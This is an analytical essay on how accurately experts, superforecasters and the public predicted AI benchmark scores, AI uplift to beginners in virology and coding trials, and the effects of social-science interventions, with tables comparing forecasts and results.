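A team can do much better than its average member. Suppose each of three virologists knows the answers to 22% of the questions. If they all know the same answers, the team scores 22%. If each one's knowledge is unrelated to the others', and the team always recognizes a correct answer when a member offers it, the team scores 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%. A model that scores 43.8% would beat the team in the first case but lose to it in the second.

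Matching the best of five teams is harder still. About 6% of virologists did at least as well as o3 on their own questions. If five teams of three were drawn at random from the same population, there would be a 60% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁵) that at least one of the fifteen people could match o3 without help from teammates. Outperforming most individual virologists is therefore weak evidence that a model can match the best team.

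TIME's article blurs this distinction. It reports that most respondents didn't expect AI to "surpass human performance" on the test until after 2030. The respondents were predicting something harder than beating the median virologist. By SecureBio's figures, a model had already done that in February 2024, ten months before the survey began.

The experts also had to make their predictions without knowing what score the best team would get. According to the abstract of the full study, the survey's findings led Williams and colleagues to run a "baselining study", in which people take a test to establish the score a model has to reach. Working with SecureBio, they found that AI had already matched the top team.

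### How late the forecasts were

"After 2030" has no upper limit, so the published result gives only the minimum size of the error. Even counting from the start of 2030, the median forecast was more than four and a half years too late. The median respondent expected to wait at least about five years, which is at least ten times as long as the actual wait of less than five months.

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to match virologists on the VCT much later than it did. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters' predictions were the closest because they predicted low success rates. If they were simply cautious about AI in general, that caution would have made their VCT forecasts less accurate.

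These errors are less damning than 68 separate mistakes would be, because all the respondents were predicting the same event and had access to much the same published evidence. If OpenAI had released o3 six months later, every error would have been six months smaller. But a company's release schedule can't account for an error of more than four years.

### Misjudging the present and misjudging the future

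To predict when AI will match a team of experts, a forecaster needs some idea of how well AI and the team do now, and how quickly AI is improving. TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know SecureBio was already testing models on this ability. The current VCT scores weren't public when they made their forecasts, because SecureBio didn't publish them until April.

Those results show how far AI had come before the survey started:

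| | Release | VCT score | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |

Before anyone answered the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the average virologist, and o3 later scored 21.7 points higher. By this rough measure, slightly more than half of o3's lead existed when the forecasters made their predictions, and the rest appeared within about six months.

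Most respondents must have underestimated the models of the time, overestimated the virologists, or both, because it is hard to believe that the typical respondent was wrong only about the pace of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 33.6%, and the best team can't have scored much above 43.8%, since o3 matched it. Somebody who knew both scores would have needed to expect progress of about 2 points a year to answer "after 2030", which is about a tenth of the actual pace.

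The experts had understandable reasons to underestimate the models. Even SecureBio was surprised to find that models had been ahead of individual virologists for a year. It asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether they used language models in their research, and all of them said no. They weren't the survey's respondents, but if the biologists in the survey were similar, many of them were judging tools they had hardly tried.

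Overestimating the virologists would have had the same effect on the forecast date. SecureBio itself had expected individual experts to find the consensus answer more often than they did. The virologists who made forecasts for the laboratory trial also overestimated its participants, who were beginners rather than experts.

An invented example shows how these mistakes combine. In January 2025, a forecaster believes that the best model scores 10% on the VCT, that models gain 5 points a year, and that the best team scores 40%. She therefore expects AI to need six years. The other rows replace her figures for the model's score and the pace with realistic ones:

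| | Score in January 2025 | Gain per year | Time to reach 40% | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast | 10% | 5 points | 6 years | January 2031 |
| With the right score | 34% | 5 points | 1.2 years | March 2026 |
| With the right pace | 10% | 20 points | 1.5 years | July 2026 |
| With both right | 34% | 20 points | 0.3 years | April 2025 |

The waiting time is the remaining gap divided by the yearly gain, so her errors multiply. She thinks the gap is five times as large as it is and progress is a quarter as fast as it is, which makes her waiting time twenty times too long. Correcting either mistake would remove most of the excess, so it makes little sense to divide her error into a percentage from the present and a percentage from the future.

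If she were right about AI's score and pace of improvement but expected the best team to score 90%, she would still be far off, predicting a wait of 2.8 years, until late 2027.

A date alone can't show which of these mistakes a respondent made. Asking respondents to estimate the models' current score and the best team's score as well would have helped to tell them apart. The difference matters because an up-to-date table of test results would correct a mistaken view of the present, but someone who underestimates the pace of progress would soon be wrong again.

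### The other capabilities in the survey

Most of the experts thought AI would probably reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues judged in 2025 that, besides the VCT result, AI had probably already reached one other capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

More recent results support that judgment, although the test may differ from the one in the survey. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks in which a model plans the whole process of obtaining a pathogen, and considers a score above 80% notable. In its 2026 documentation, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%.

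Thresholds like this can make it hard to say when AI reached a capability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had scored 77% on one of the two tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 82%. Anthropic attributed this to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and often leaving out small steps that earn points. A forecast of when a new model would pass 80% could therefore be wrong because of the length of the model's answers.

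Williams and colleagues also asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory trial, in which people with AI succeeded slightly more often at producing a harmless virus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI has enabled even 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus.

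Both capabilities that Williams and colleagues counted as reached, or probably reached, in 2025 involve a model answering questions on its own. This may be partly because researchers can give a new model a written test within days of its release, but need months to find out what beginners can do with it in a laboratory.

### VCT scores in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 models score well above o3. Anthropic has also changed how it runs the test, to suit models that can spend more or less time reasoning, and has published some results from both versions:

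| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 58% |

Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 on the original version and lower on the updated one, so differences of three or four points between models mean little, and Anthropic doesn't consider them meaningful either. The difference from o3's 43.8% is larger, but different organizations ran the tests, and differences in their methods may explain some of it.

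Even if o3 only matched the best team in 2025, or fell slightly short of it, models that score 11 to 15 points higher would have outperformed that team by 2026, still years before the median forecast.

Progress on the VCT has slowed. The best score rose by about 10 points in the six months before April 2025, and by only about 15 in the year or more after that. The three newest models in the table, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored within a few points of one another. Models may be improving more slowly at virology, or many of the questions they still get wrong may have disputed answers or depend on details that nobody could work out from the description, in which case even a perfect virologist would score below 100%.

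The VCT is also no longer very useful as a warning. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches 22.1%, the average for individual virologists, and leading models have scored above that since 2024. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai, a SecureBio researcher, says models have come close to the maximum useful score on many biology tests, and that measuring abilities beyond those of human experts will require new kinds of test.

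Some developers now report scores on only part of the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits 172 image-based questions from a 279-question version of the test and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test. Anyone using recent scores to judge the old forecasts has to check which questions the model answered.

### Why a high score does not measure uplift

The survey's respondents were predicting how well a model would do on its own, without a beginner using it. In the VCT, an experienced virologist has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and written them down clearly, and nobody has to carry out the model's answer. As Cai points out, the test covers only a single exchange, whereas a person in a laboratory may need to describe a problem, try the advice and come back with a new question several times.

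SecureBio acknowledges that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring non-experts to the point where they need expert advice, and that the VCT covers the problems people are most likely to get stuck on at that point. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to the scores, but it assumes that beginners will recognize when they are stuck and describe the problem well enough.

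The laboratory trial tested that assumption a few months after o3 had matched the top team, and it found no clear benefit from AI. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecaster had expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. The median forecaster had also expected AI to match the top team on the VCT years later than it did.

The gap between scores and uplift seems to be smaller when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, found that language models can enable people with little training in biology to perform at or above expert level on such tasks. Good advice mostly completes a written problem, but a beginner in a laboratory still has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive.

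Anthropic asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 on biological scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which is for advice comparable to that of a world-leading expert. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of uplift, but they suggest that a model can score more than twice as high as the average virologist on the VCT and still be only moderately useful to experts.

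Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes into their plans. A benchmark can't measure this difference because its score doesn't depend on who uses the model. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio calls it an open question how benchmark results translate into changes in real-world risk.

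## How well people predict the results of experiments in general

The three AI cases are too few to show whether AI is unusually hard to predict. Most of the other evidence comes from the social sciences, where researchers have collected predictions about interventions such as cash grants, training programs and text-message reminders. Economists built the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and visitors predict its main results. It has collected 76,313 predictions about 150 studies.

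### One hundred projects

DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed all 100 projects posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Of these projects, 66 had results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects (the difference a program or other intervention makes), but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger.

DellaVigna and Vivalt included every project, so they couldn't select the ones with especially inaccurate forecasts. But a third of the projects had no results yet. If studies that find no effect take longer to report, the true overestimate is larger than they found.

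*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reviews 104 papers that contain forecasts, some collected through the same platform. In an earlier, preliminary analysis, Evans and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, with a median of 0.12. A standard deviation measures how much people differ on some outcome. An effect of 0.10 would move a person from the middle of a group to above about 54% of it.

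The median forecasts for the laboratory trial were much further off, overstating the gain from AI by 16.4 percentage points. The control group's success rate was 6.6%, so one standard deviation is √(0.066 × 0.934), or about 25 percentage points, and the overestimate was about 0.66 standard deviations. Even if the true gain was 6.9 points, the top of the trial's confidence interval, the predicted gain of 15 points was 0.33 standard deviations too high. This comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because rare outcomes have small standard deviations, which make the same error in percentage points look larger, and because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in an average like 0.10.

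The 0.10 may be too high. Evans and colleagues found that many researchers collect forecasts only after seeing their results. Researchers who found no effect have the most to gain from doing this. Studies with forecasts would then include too many null results, which would make forecasters look more optimistic than they are. Consistent with this, measured effects clustered more closely around zero in papers whose authors hadn't registered their plans before seeing the results.

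### Who predicts better

Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters on the platform, but expertise in the field of a study didn't help. This fits the laboratory trial, where superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than virologists' were. A paid panel of repeat forecasters also did better than other users. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain this, because repeat forecasters in general had no such advantage.

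People who predicted one study well tended to predict others well, so DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of "superforecasters" from forecasters' records on the platform. This group is not the same as the people who won the geopolitical tournaments.

Forecasters who said they were confident were less accurate, though Vivalt (2025) notes that most earlier research found otherwise. The platform follows the same people from study to study, so she could trace the result to overconfident forecasters. A confident answer is therefore a reason to check the person's record, if there is one.

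### Forecasters who learned of a failed pilot

Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a pilot, or small preliminary study, helps people make a realistic forecast. They asked 280 academics, graduate students and policy researchers to predict the results of a trial in Pakistan, in which provincial politicians recorded messages for automated phone calls to their constituents. Some calls included a question that people could answer by pressing a key.

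The forecasters predicted how the calls would change people's opinions, in standard deviations:

| Effect of the call on | Average forecast | Main trial | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the politician | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Opinion of the government | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Readiness to hold politicians accountable | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

After giving these forecasts, everyone learned that the pilot had found no effect and could then revise their answers. Ahrenshop and colleagues report that people remained far too optimistic and conclude that experts may cling to the belief that a program will work.

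The forecasters' behavior was more reasonable than it sounds, because "no effect found" was a poor summary of the pilot. The pilot had only 1,200 households. If half of them got the call, its margin of error was about 0.11 in either direction, so its results were only weak evidence against a forecast of 0.09. The pilot's three estimates average 0.05, and the forecasts average 0.07.

The evidence on participation is stronger, because Ahrenshop and colleagues randomized whether forecasters saw the pilot's results before predicting participation. Among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with this kind of research, those who hadn't seen the results predicted that 56% of people who picked up the phone would answer the politician's question. Those who had seen them predicted 40%. Forecasters who called themselves familiar with the research predicted about 53% in either case. The actual figure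 was 24%, so seeing the pilot's results improved only the unfamiliar group's predictions. The familiar group may have assumed that the researchers had fixed the pilot's problems.

### Behavioral scientists against a forecast of zero

An overestimate matters less if the forecast still beats a crude guess. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the predictions of 640 behavioral scientists in five studies with simple rules, such as "the treatment will do nothing". Four of the studies asked for these predictions:

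| | Average prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from 53 ways of encouraging exercise | 2.5 | about 0.2 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from 22 kinds of text message | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Percentage-point rise in a desired behavior in 126 trials of "nudges" (small changes in how people meet a choice) | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding replicates | 54% | 32% |

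In the fifth study, economists predicted how hard people would work at a dull key-pressing task under different incentives. They expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the average score of 2,029 by 71 points, but it fell by 25.

In the first three studies, predicting that every treatment would have no effect was more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. For the flu messages, the scientists' average squared error was 64, compared with 4.8 for a forecast of zero. Bowen scored each scientist separately, and averaging their forecasts would remove much of that error, but not the bias they share. They overestimated the effect of the flu messages by 2.4 on average, so the squared error of their combined forecast would be at least 5.8 (2.4 squared), still above the 4.8 for a forecast of zero. The same calculation gives at least 11.4 for the nudges, compared with 7.5 for a forecast of zero,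 and at least 5.4 for the gym, compared with 0.03.

### Wrong about the size, right about the order

Bowen's result and the finding that average forecasts are a good guide to actual effects can both be true, because one is about the size of forecasting errors and the other is about whether forecasts show which treatments work better. Forecasting zero for all 53 exercise programs gives small errors but doesn't help anyone choose among them, while someone who overestimates every program by two visits a week makes large errors and still picks the best one.

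The economist Nicholas Otis tested how well expert forecasts identify the more effective of two policies. According to The Living Library's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a single expert picked the more effective policy 65% of the time, while the average forecast of 30 experts picked it 86% of the time. Averaging the forecasts of ten experts was enough for most of the improvement.

People don't always predict the order of results correctly. Across the papers that Evans and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between average forecasts and standardized effects was only 0.28. In one study in their review, researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and asked economists how many would be returned to their owners. The economists predicted 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with about $13, and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists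 were right about the wallets with $94 but didn't predict that return rates would rise with the amount of money.

This limits what the AI trials can show about forecasters. Economists and machine-learning researchers each predicted a single speedup for METR's coding trial, so their forecasts can't show whether they could rank effects. The developers each made predictions for many tasks, and they ranked those tasks fairly well.

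Language models can now make such forecasts too, and they beat a forecast of zero. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the mean squared error of GPT-6 Astra was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. This shows that the plan of an experiment often contains enough information to predict the result better than a simple rule would. It doesn't show that the model would have beaten Bowen's scientists, because the studies differ from his.

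### Why people expect too much

Forecasters learn what to expect partly from published studies, which tend to overstate effects. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and many small trials test it, each with a standard error of 0.10. A trial's result is statistically significant only if the estimated effect is about 0.20 or more, twice the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, their readers will mostly see effects at least twice the true size. Bowen cites an estimate that the academic literature overstates the effect of nudges sixfold.

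Ahrenshop and colleagues doubt that this explains their forecasters' optimism, because researchers often read about failures. About half of the randomized trials in economics find no significant effect, as do between a third and a half of those in leading political science journals. But a literature that reports many failures can still exaggerate the successes, and forecasters who read it would then expect too much on average, even though they know that treatments often fail.

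Even accurate studies can lead to a wrong prediction if the next study differs from them, as METR's trial differed from the earlier coding experiments. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) treats such differences and publication bias as separate sources of error, and adjusts past results for both.

People also tend to picture the treatment working as its designers intended. Bowen gives the example of telling gym members that they are "gritty". A forecaster thinks about the compliment and overlooks the work schedules, moods and weather that decide whether somebody goes to the gym over the next four weeks. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend imagining the whole range of effects on different people before guessing the average. If 30 people in 100 follow a program properly and gain 10 points, 30 follow it halfheartedly and gain 3, and 40 drop out or ignore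 it and gain nothing, the average gain is 3.9, but someone who pictures only the first group will predict 10.

The Pakistani trial offers some evidence that forecasters neglect partial use. Asking people to predict participation first should have reminded them that many households would ignore the calls, but it made no difference to the effects they predicted. But misjudging participation can't have been the main reason the predicted effects were too large. The average forecasts imply that about 25% of households would pick up the phone and answer the question, and about 17% did. Reducing the predicted effects in proportion would lower their average from 0.07 to 0.05, still several times the measured 0.01.

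Behavioral scientists may also believe in behavioral science because people who doubt it choose other careers. Running trials might correct this. In the study of nudges, scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for those who had run none, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Correcting a forecast

If forecasters usually expect too much, it makes sense to lower their forecasts, as DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend. They also recommend giving more weight to people with good records. In the nudge trials, for example, scientists predicted an average effect of 4.98 percentage points, and the result was 1.61. One could correct a new forecast by subtracting the average overestimate of 3.37 points, or by multiplying the forecast by 1.61/4.98, or 0.32.

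The forecasts for the flu messages and the gym can serve as new cases:

| | Forecast | After subtracting 3.37 | After multiplying by 0.32 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gym visits per week | 2.5 | cannot apply | 0.8 | about 0.2 |

Both corrections bring the flu forecast much closer to the result, though they correct too much. Subtraction can't be used on the gym forecast, which is in visits rather than percentage points. Multiplication improves that forecast but leaves it about five times too high. Subtraction also fails for small forecasts, because it would turn a predicted benefit of 2 points into a predicted harm of 1.4 points.

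With enough past studies, a researcher can do better by fitting a line to the forecasts and results to estimate how much the effect increases, on average, as the forecast increases. Vivalt found a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra's forecasts. When the model predicted that one effect would be 0.10 larger than another, it was about 0.086 larger on average, so these forecasts need little shrinking. Applying a correction estimated from human forecasts of nudges would make them less accurate.

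The same danger arises with forecasts about AI. Multiplying by 0.32 would have helped in the laboratory trial, cutting the predicted gain from 15 percentage points to about 5, well inside the confidence interval. In METR's trial, it would have cut the experts' predicted saving from about 38% to 12%. That is closer to the measured slowdown but still a speedup, because multiplying by a positive number can't change the direction of a forecast. In the Copilot experiment, where programmers had guessed too low, it would have lowered their guess from 35% to 11%, further from the measured saving of 55.8%.

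A past error may also reflect how researchers asked the question. DellaVigna and colleagues found that people gave higher forecasts on a slider with a wider range, so a correction based on one survey might not suit another with a different slider. Forecasters who know about the usual optimism may also have allowed for it already. After the laboratory results came out, the median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was a 7% success rate with AI. Multiplying that by 0.32 would give about 2%, less than half the rate the first trial measured with older models.

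## Whether the errors run in one direction

In both uplift trials with recorded forecasts, people expected AI to help more than it did. In the virology survey, respondents expected AI to match the experts years later than it did.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task with AI, coding trial | 34 economists | 39% fall | 19% rise | Overestimate |
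| Time per task with AI, coding trial | 54 machine-learning researchers | 38% fall | 19% rise | Overestimate |
| Time per task with AI, coding trial | 16 developers | 24% fall | 19% rise | Overestimate |
| Change due to AI in the share of beginners who complete three laboratory tasks | 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists | 15-point gain | 1.4-point loss | Overestimate |
| Date when AI matches the top team on the VCT | 68 experts and superforecasters | After 2030 | April 2025 | Underestimate |

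The table has four overestimates, but they come from only two trials.

### Many forecasters, two outcomes

The 104 people who made forecasts for the coding trial were all predicting the same effect, and nearly all of them were too high because that effect turned out so low. If METR had measured a 60% fall in time, the same forecasts from at least three quarters of the economists and machine-learning researchers would have been too low. Asking more people about the same trial would measure their beliefs more precisely, but more trials are needed to find out whether those beliefs are usually too high.

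Two trials are too few to show a general bias, even though both forecasts missed by a wide margin. If errors are equally likely in either direction, two forecasts will both be overestimates one time in four. Three in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, which still isn't rare, and five in a row only one time in 32.

### Forecasts of test scores

There are many more forecasts of how well models do on their own. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers. On four AI tests, the forecasters had given these probabilities to what then happened:

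| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better models tend to raise scores on many tests at once. If the outcomes always happened together, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI, but they may have made one mistake about its general pace rather than four separate mistakes.

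The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five and 14% about two. A model could gain three problems partly by luck, and because the forecast was for the best score, one lucky result could be enough to raise it.

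In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts, including some that Todd made as a LEAP member. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

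The largest error Todd describes is in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Other forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very fast progress toward superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Todd also finds that the leaders of AI companies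 were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

An older analysis also found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites this 2021 analysis, which covered 64 AI questions on a public forecasting site. Not all forecasters, therefore, consistently underestimate AI.

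The timing of these checks also matters, because a forecast can be shown to be too slow before its date arrives, but not too fast. Suppose a panel predicts that AI will reach ten milestones in 2030, and AI reaches five between 2026 and 2029 and the other five between 2031 and 2034. The panel has no bias, but anyone who checks in 2027 will find a few early milestones and no late ones. This problem affects the forecasts for the virology test, the Olympiad and the open problem in mathematics.

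Forecasts of a score on a fixed date can miss in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted the best scores at the end of 2025:

| | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
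| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. But the respondents were unusual, since most had worked on or studied AI and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They could also see the current scores, and some answered after OpenAI had announced much better results for o3. People like this seem to predict test scores fairly well a year ahead, with a slight tendency to underestimate progress.

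### Job interviews and persuasion

In one large trial, AI did better than most forecasters expected. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or with an AI that spoke to them. Human recruiters then judged every interview and decided whom to hire. The firm also asked 173 recruiters to predict how the AI interviews would compare:

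| | Expected lower with AI | Expected no difference | Expected higher with AI | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got a job offer | 36% | 49% | 15% | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants still employed a month after starting | 48% | 39% | 13% | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The recruiters' error was only a mild underestimate. They predicted only a direction, not an amount, and those who expected no difference in offers were off by about one applicant in a hundred. With more than 50,000 applicants in the two groups, chance can't easily explain the gain (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points), but a smaller trial would probably not have detected it.

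The recruiters also weren't neutral, since the AI was doing part of their job. The firm surveyed them after the experiment, in which 98 of them had together evaluated 82% of the applicants. Those who had seen the AI's interviews could have noticed that they were making more offers. Finally, the AI replaced the interviewer instead of helping one, so the trial is a poor match for the coding and laboratory trials.

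AI has also done very well in trials of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on political issues in written conversations. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

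Hackenburg and colleagues compare the AI with human persuaders rather than with a forecast, so these results can't count as evidence of underestimation, though many people would probably have guessed lower. Recorded forecasts for trials of AI in teaching and medicine are also hard to find.

### Beginners working at a computer

The largest measured gain for beginners in biology has the same problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on hard written and programming problems for up to 13 hours. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight problem sets had expert scores, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them.

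Nobody seems to have forecast this result. The researchers collected participants' answers, notes and confidence in their answers, but don't describe asking anyone to predict the gain. Forecasters in the laboratory trial expected AI to multiply beginners' success by about 2.25. That figure would have been too low here, but forecasters might well have expected AI to help more with written problems than with laboratory work.

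The figure of 4.16 may also be somewhat too high. The ten people who answered most of the written questions alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Most people working on written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to keep working on a difficult problem when they had no AI.

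The participants used models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The laboratory trial took place that summer, but its combined estimate was only 1.42 times the control group's success rate, with an interval that included no effect. The kind of work may therefore matter as much as the model. A forecaster who uses one general estimate of how much AI helps beginners will be wrong about at least one of these studies.

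### Four explanations and what they predict

At least four explanations could account for the errors. They make different predictions about which way forecasts should miss:

| | Coding trial | Laboratory trial | Virology test | Job interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overestimate most treatments | Overestimate | Overestimate | No prediction | Overestimate |
| Forecasters have outdated knowledge of models | Underestimate | Underestimate | Underestimate | Underestimate |
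| Surprising comparisons are likelier to be published | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| People underrate models but overrate what users get from them | Overestimate | Overestimate | Underestimate | Underestimate |
| What happened | Overestimate | Overestimate | Underestimate | Underestimate |

The only explanation that matches all four cases is that people underrate models and overrate what users get from them. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits results one already knows. More than one explanation may be partly right.

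### People overestimate most treatments

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters overestimate the effects of social programs on average. If the errors about AI are just another example of this, they should be about as large as the errors about cash grants or text messages, and forecasters who know more about AI should make similar errors to those who know less.

The error in the laboratory trial was more than six times the usual overestimate in social science experiments. A single trial can differ a lot from the average, but general optimism could explain the whole error only if it were unusually strong in this trial.

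It also can't explain why the recruiters expected so little of the AI interviewer, or why programmers in the Copilot experiment, including those who had only watched a demonstration, underestimated how much Copilot helped.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated green technology, so they were not generally pessimistic or optimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

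### Forecasters have outdated knowledge of models

AI improves so quickly that a forecaster's knowledge of it can be months out of date. If this is the main cause of the errors, forecasters should underestimate how much AI helps in every kind of study, and those with the latest information should be the most accurate.

The test-score forecasts partly fit this pattern. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example of how quickly information can go out of date. On April 20, 2026, the institute began asking LEAP members to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The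 record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Correcting for outdated information doesn't remove the error, though. Respondents in Epoch AI's survey also predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure they saw, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the gap, and the rest comes from underestimating growth.

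People who follow AI closely also make this mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* discusses predictions for the year made in mid-January. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks already looked too cautious. Todd blames similar misses on two errors. One was placing forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. The other was expecting a test score that had risen from 2% to 4% to rise later from 10% to 12%, when scores at that stage tend to double, from 10% to 20%.

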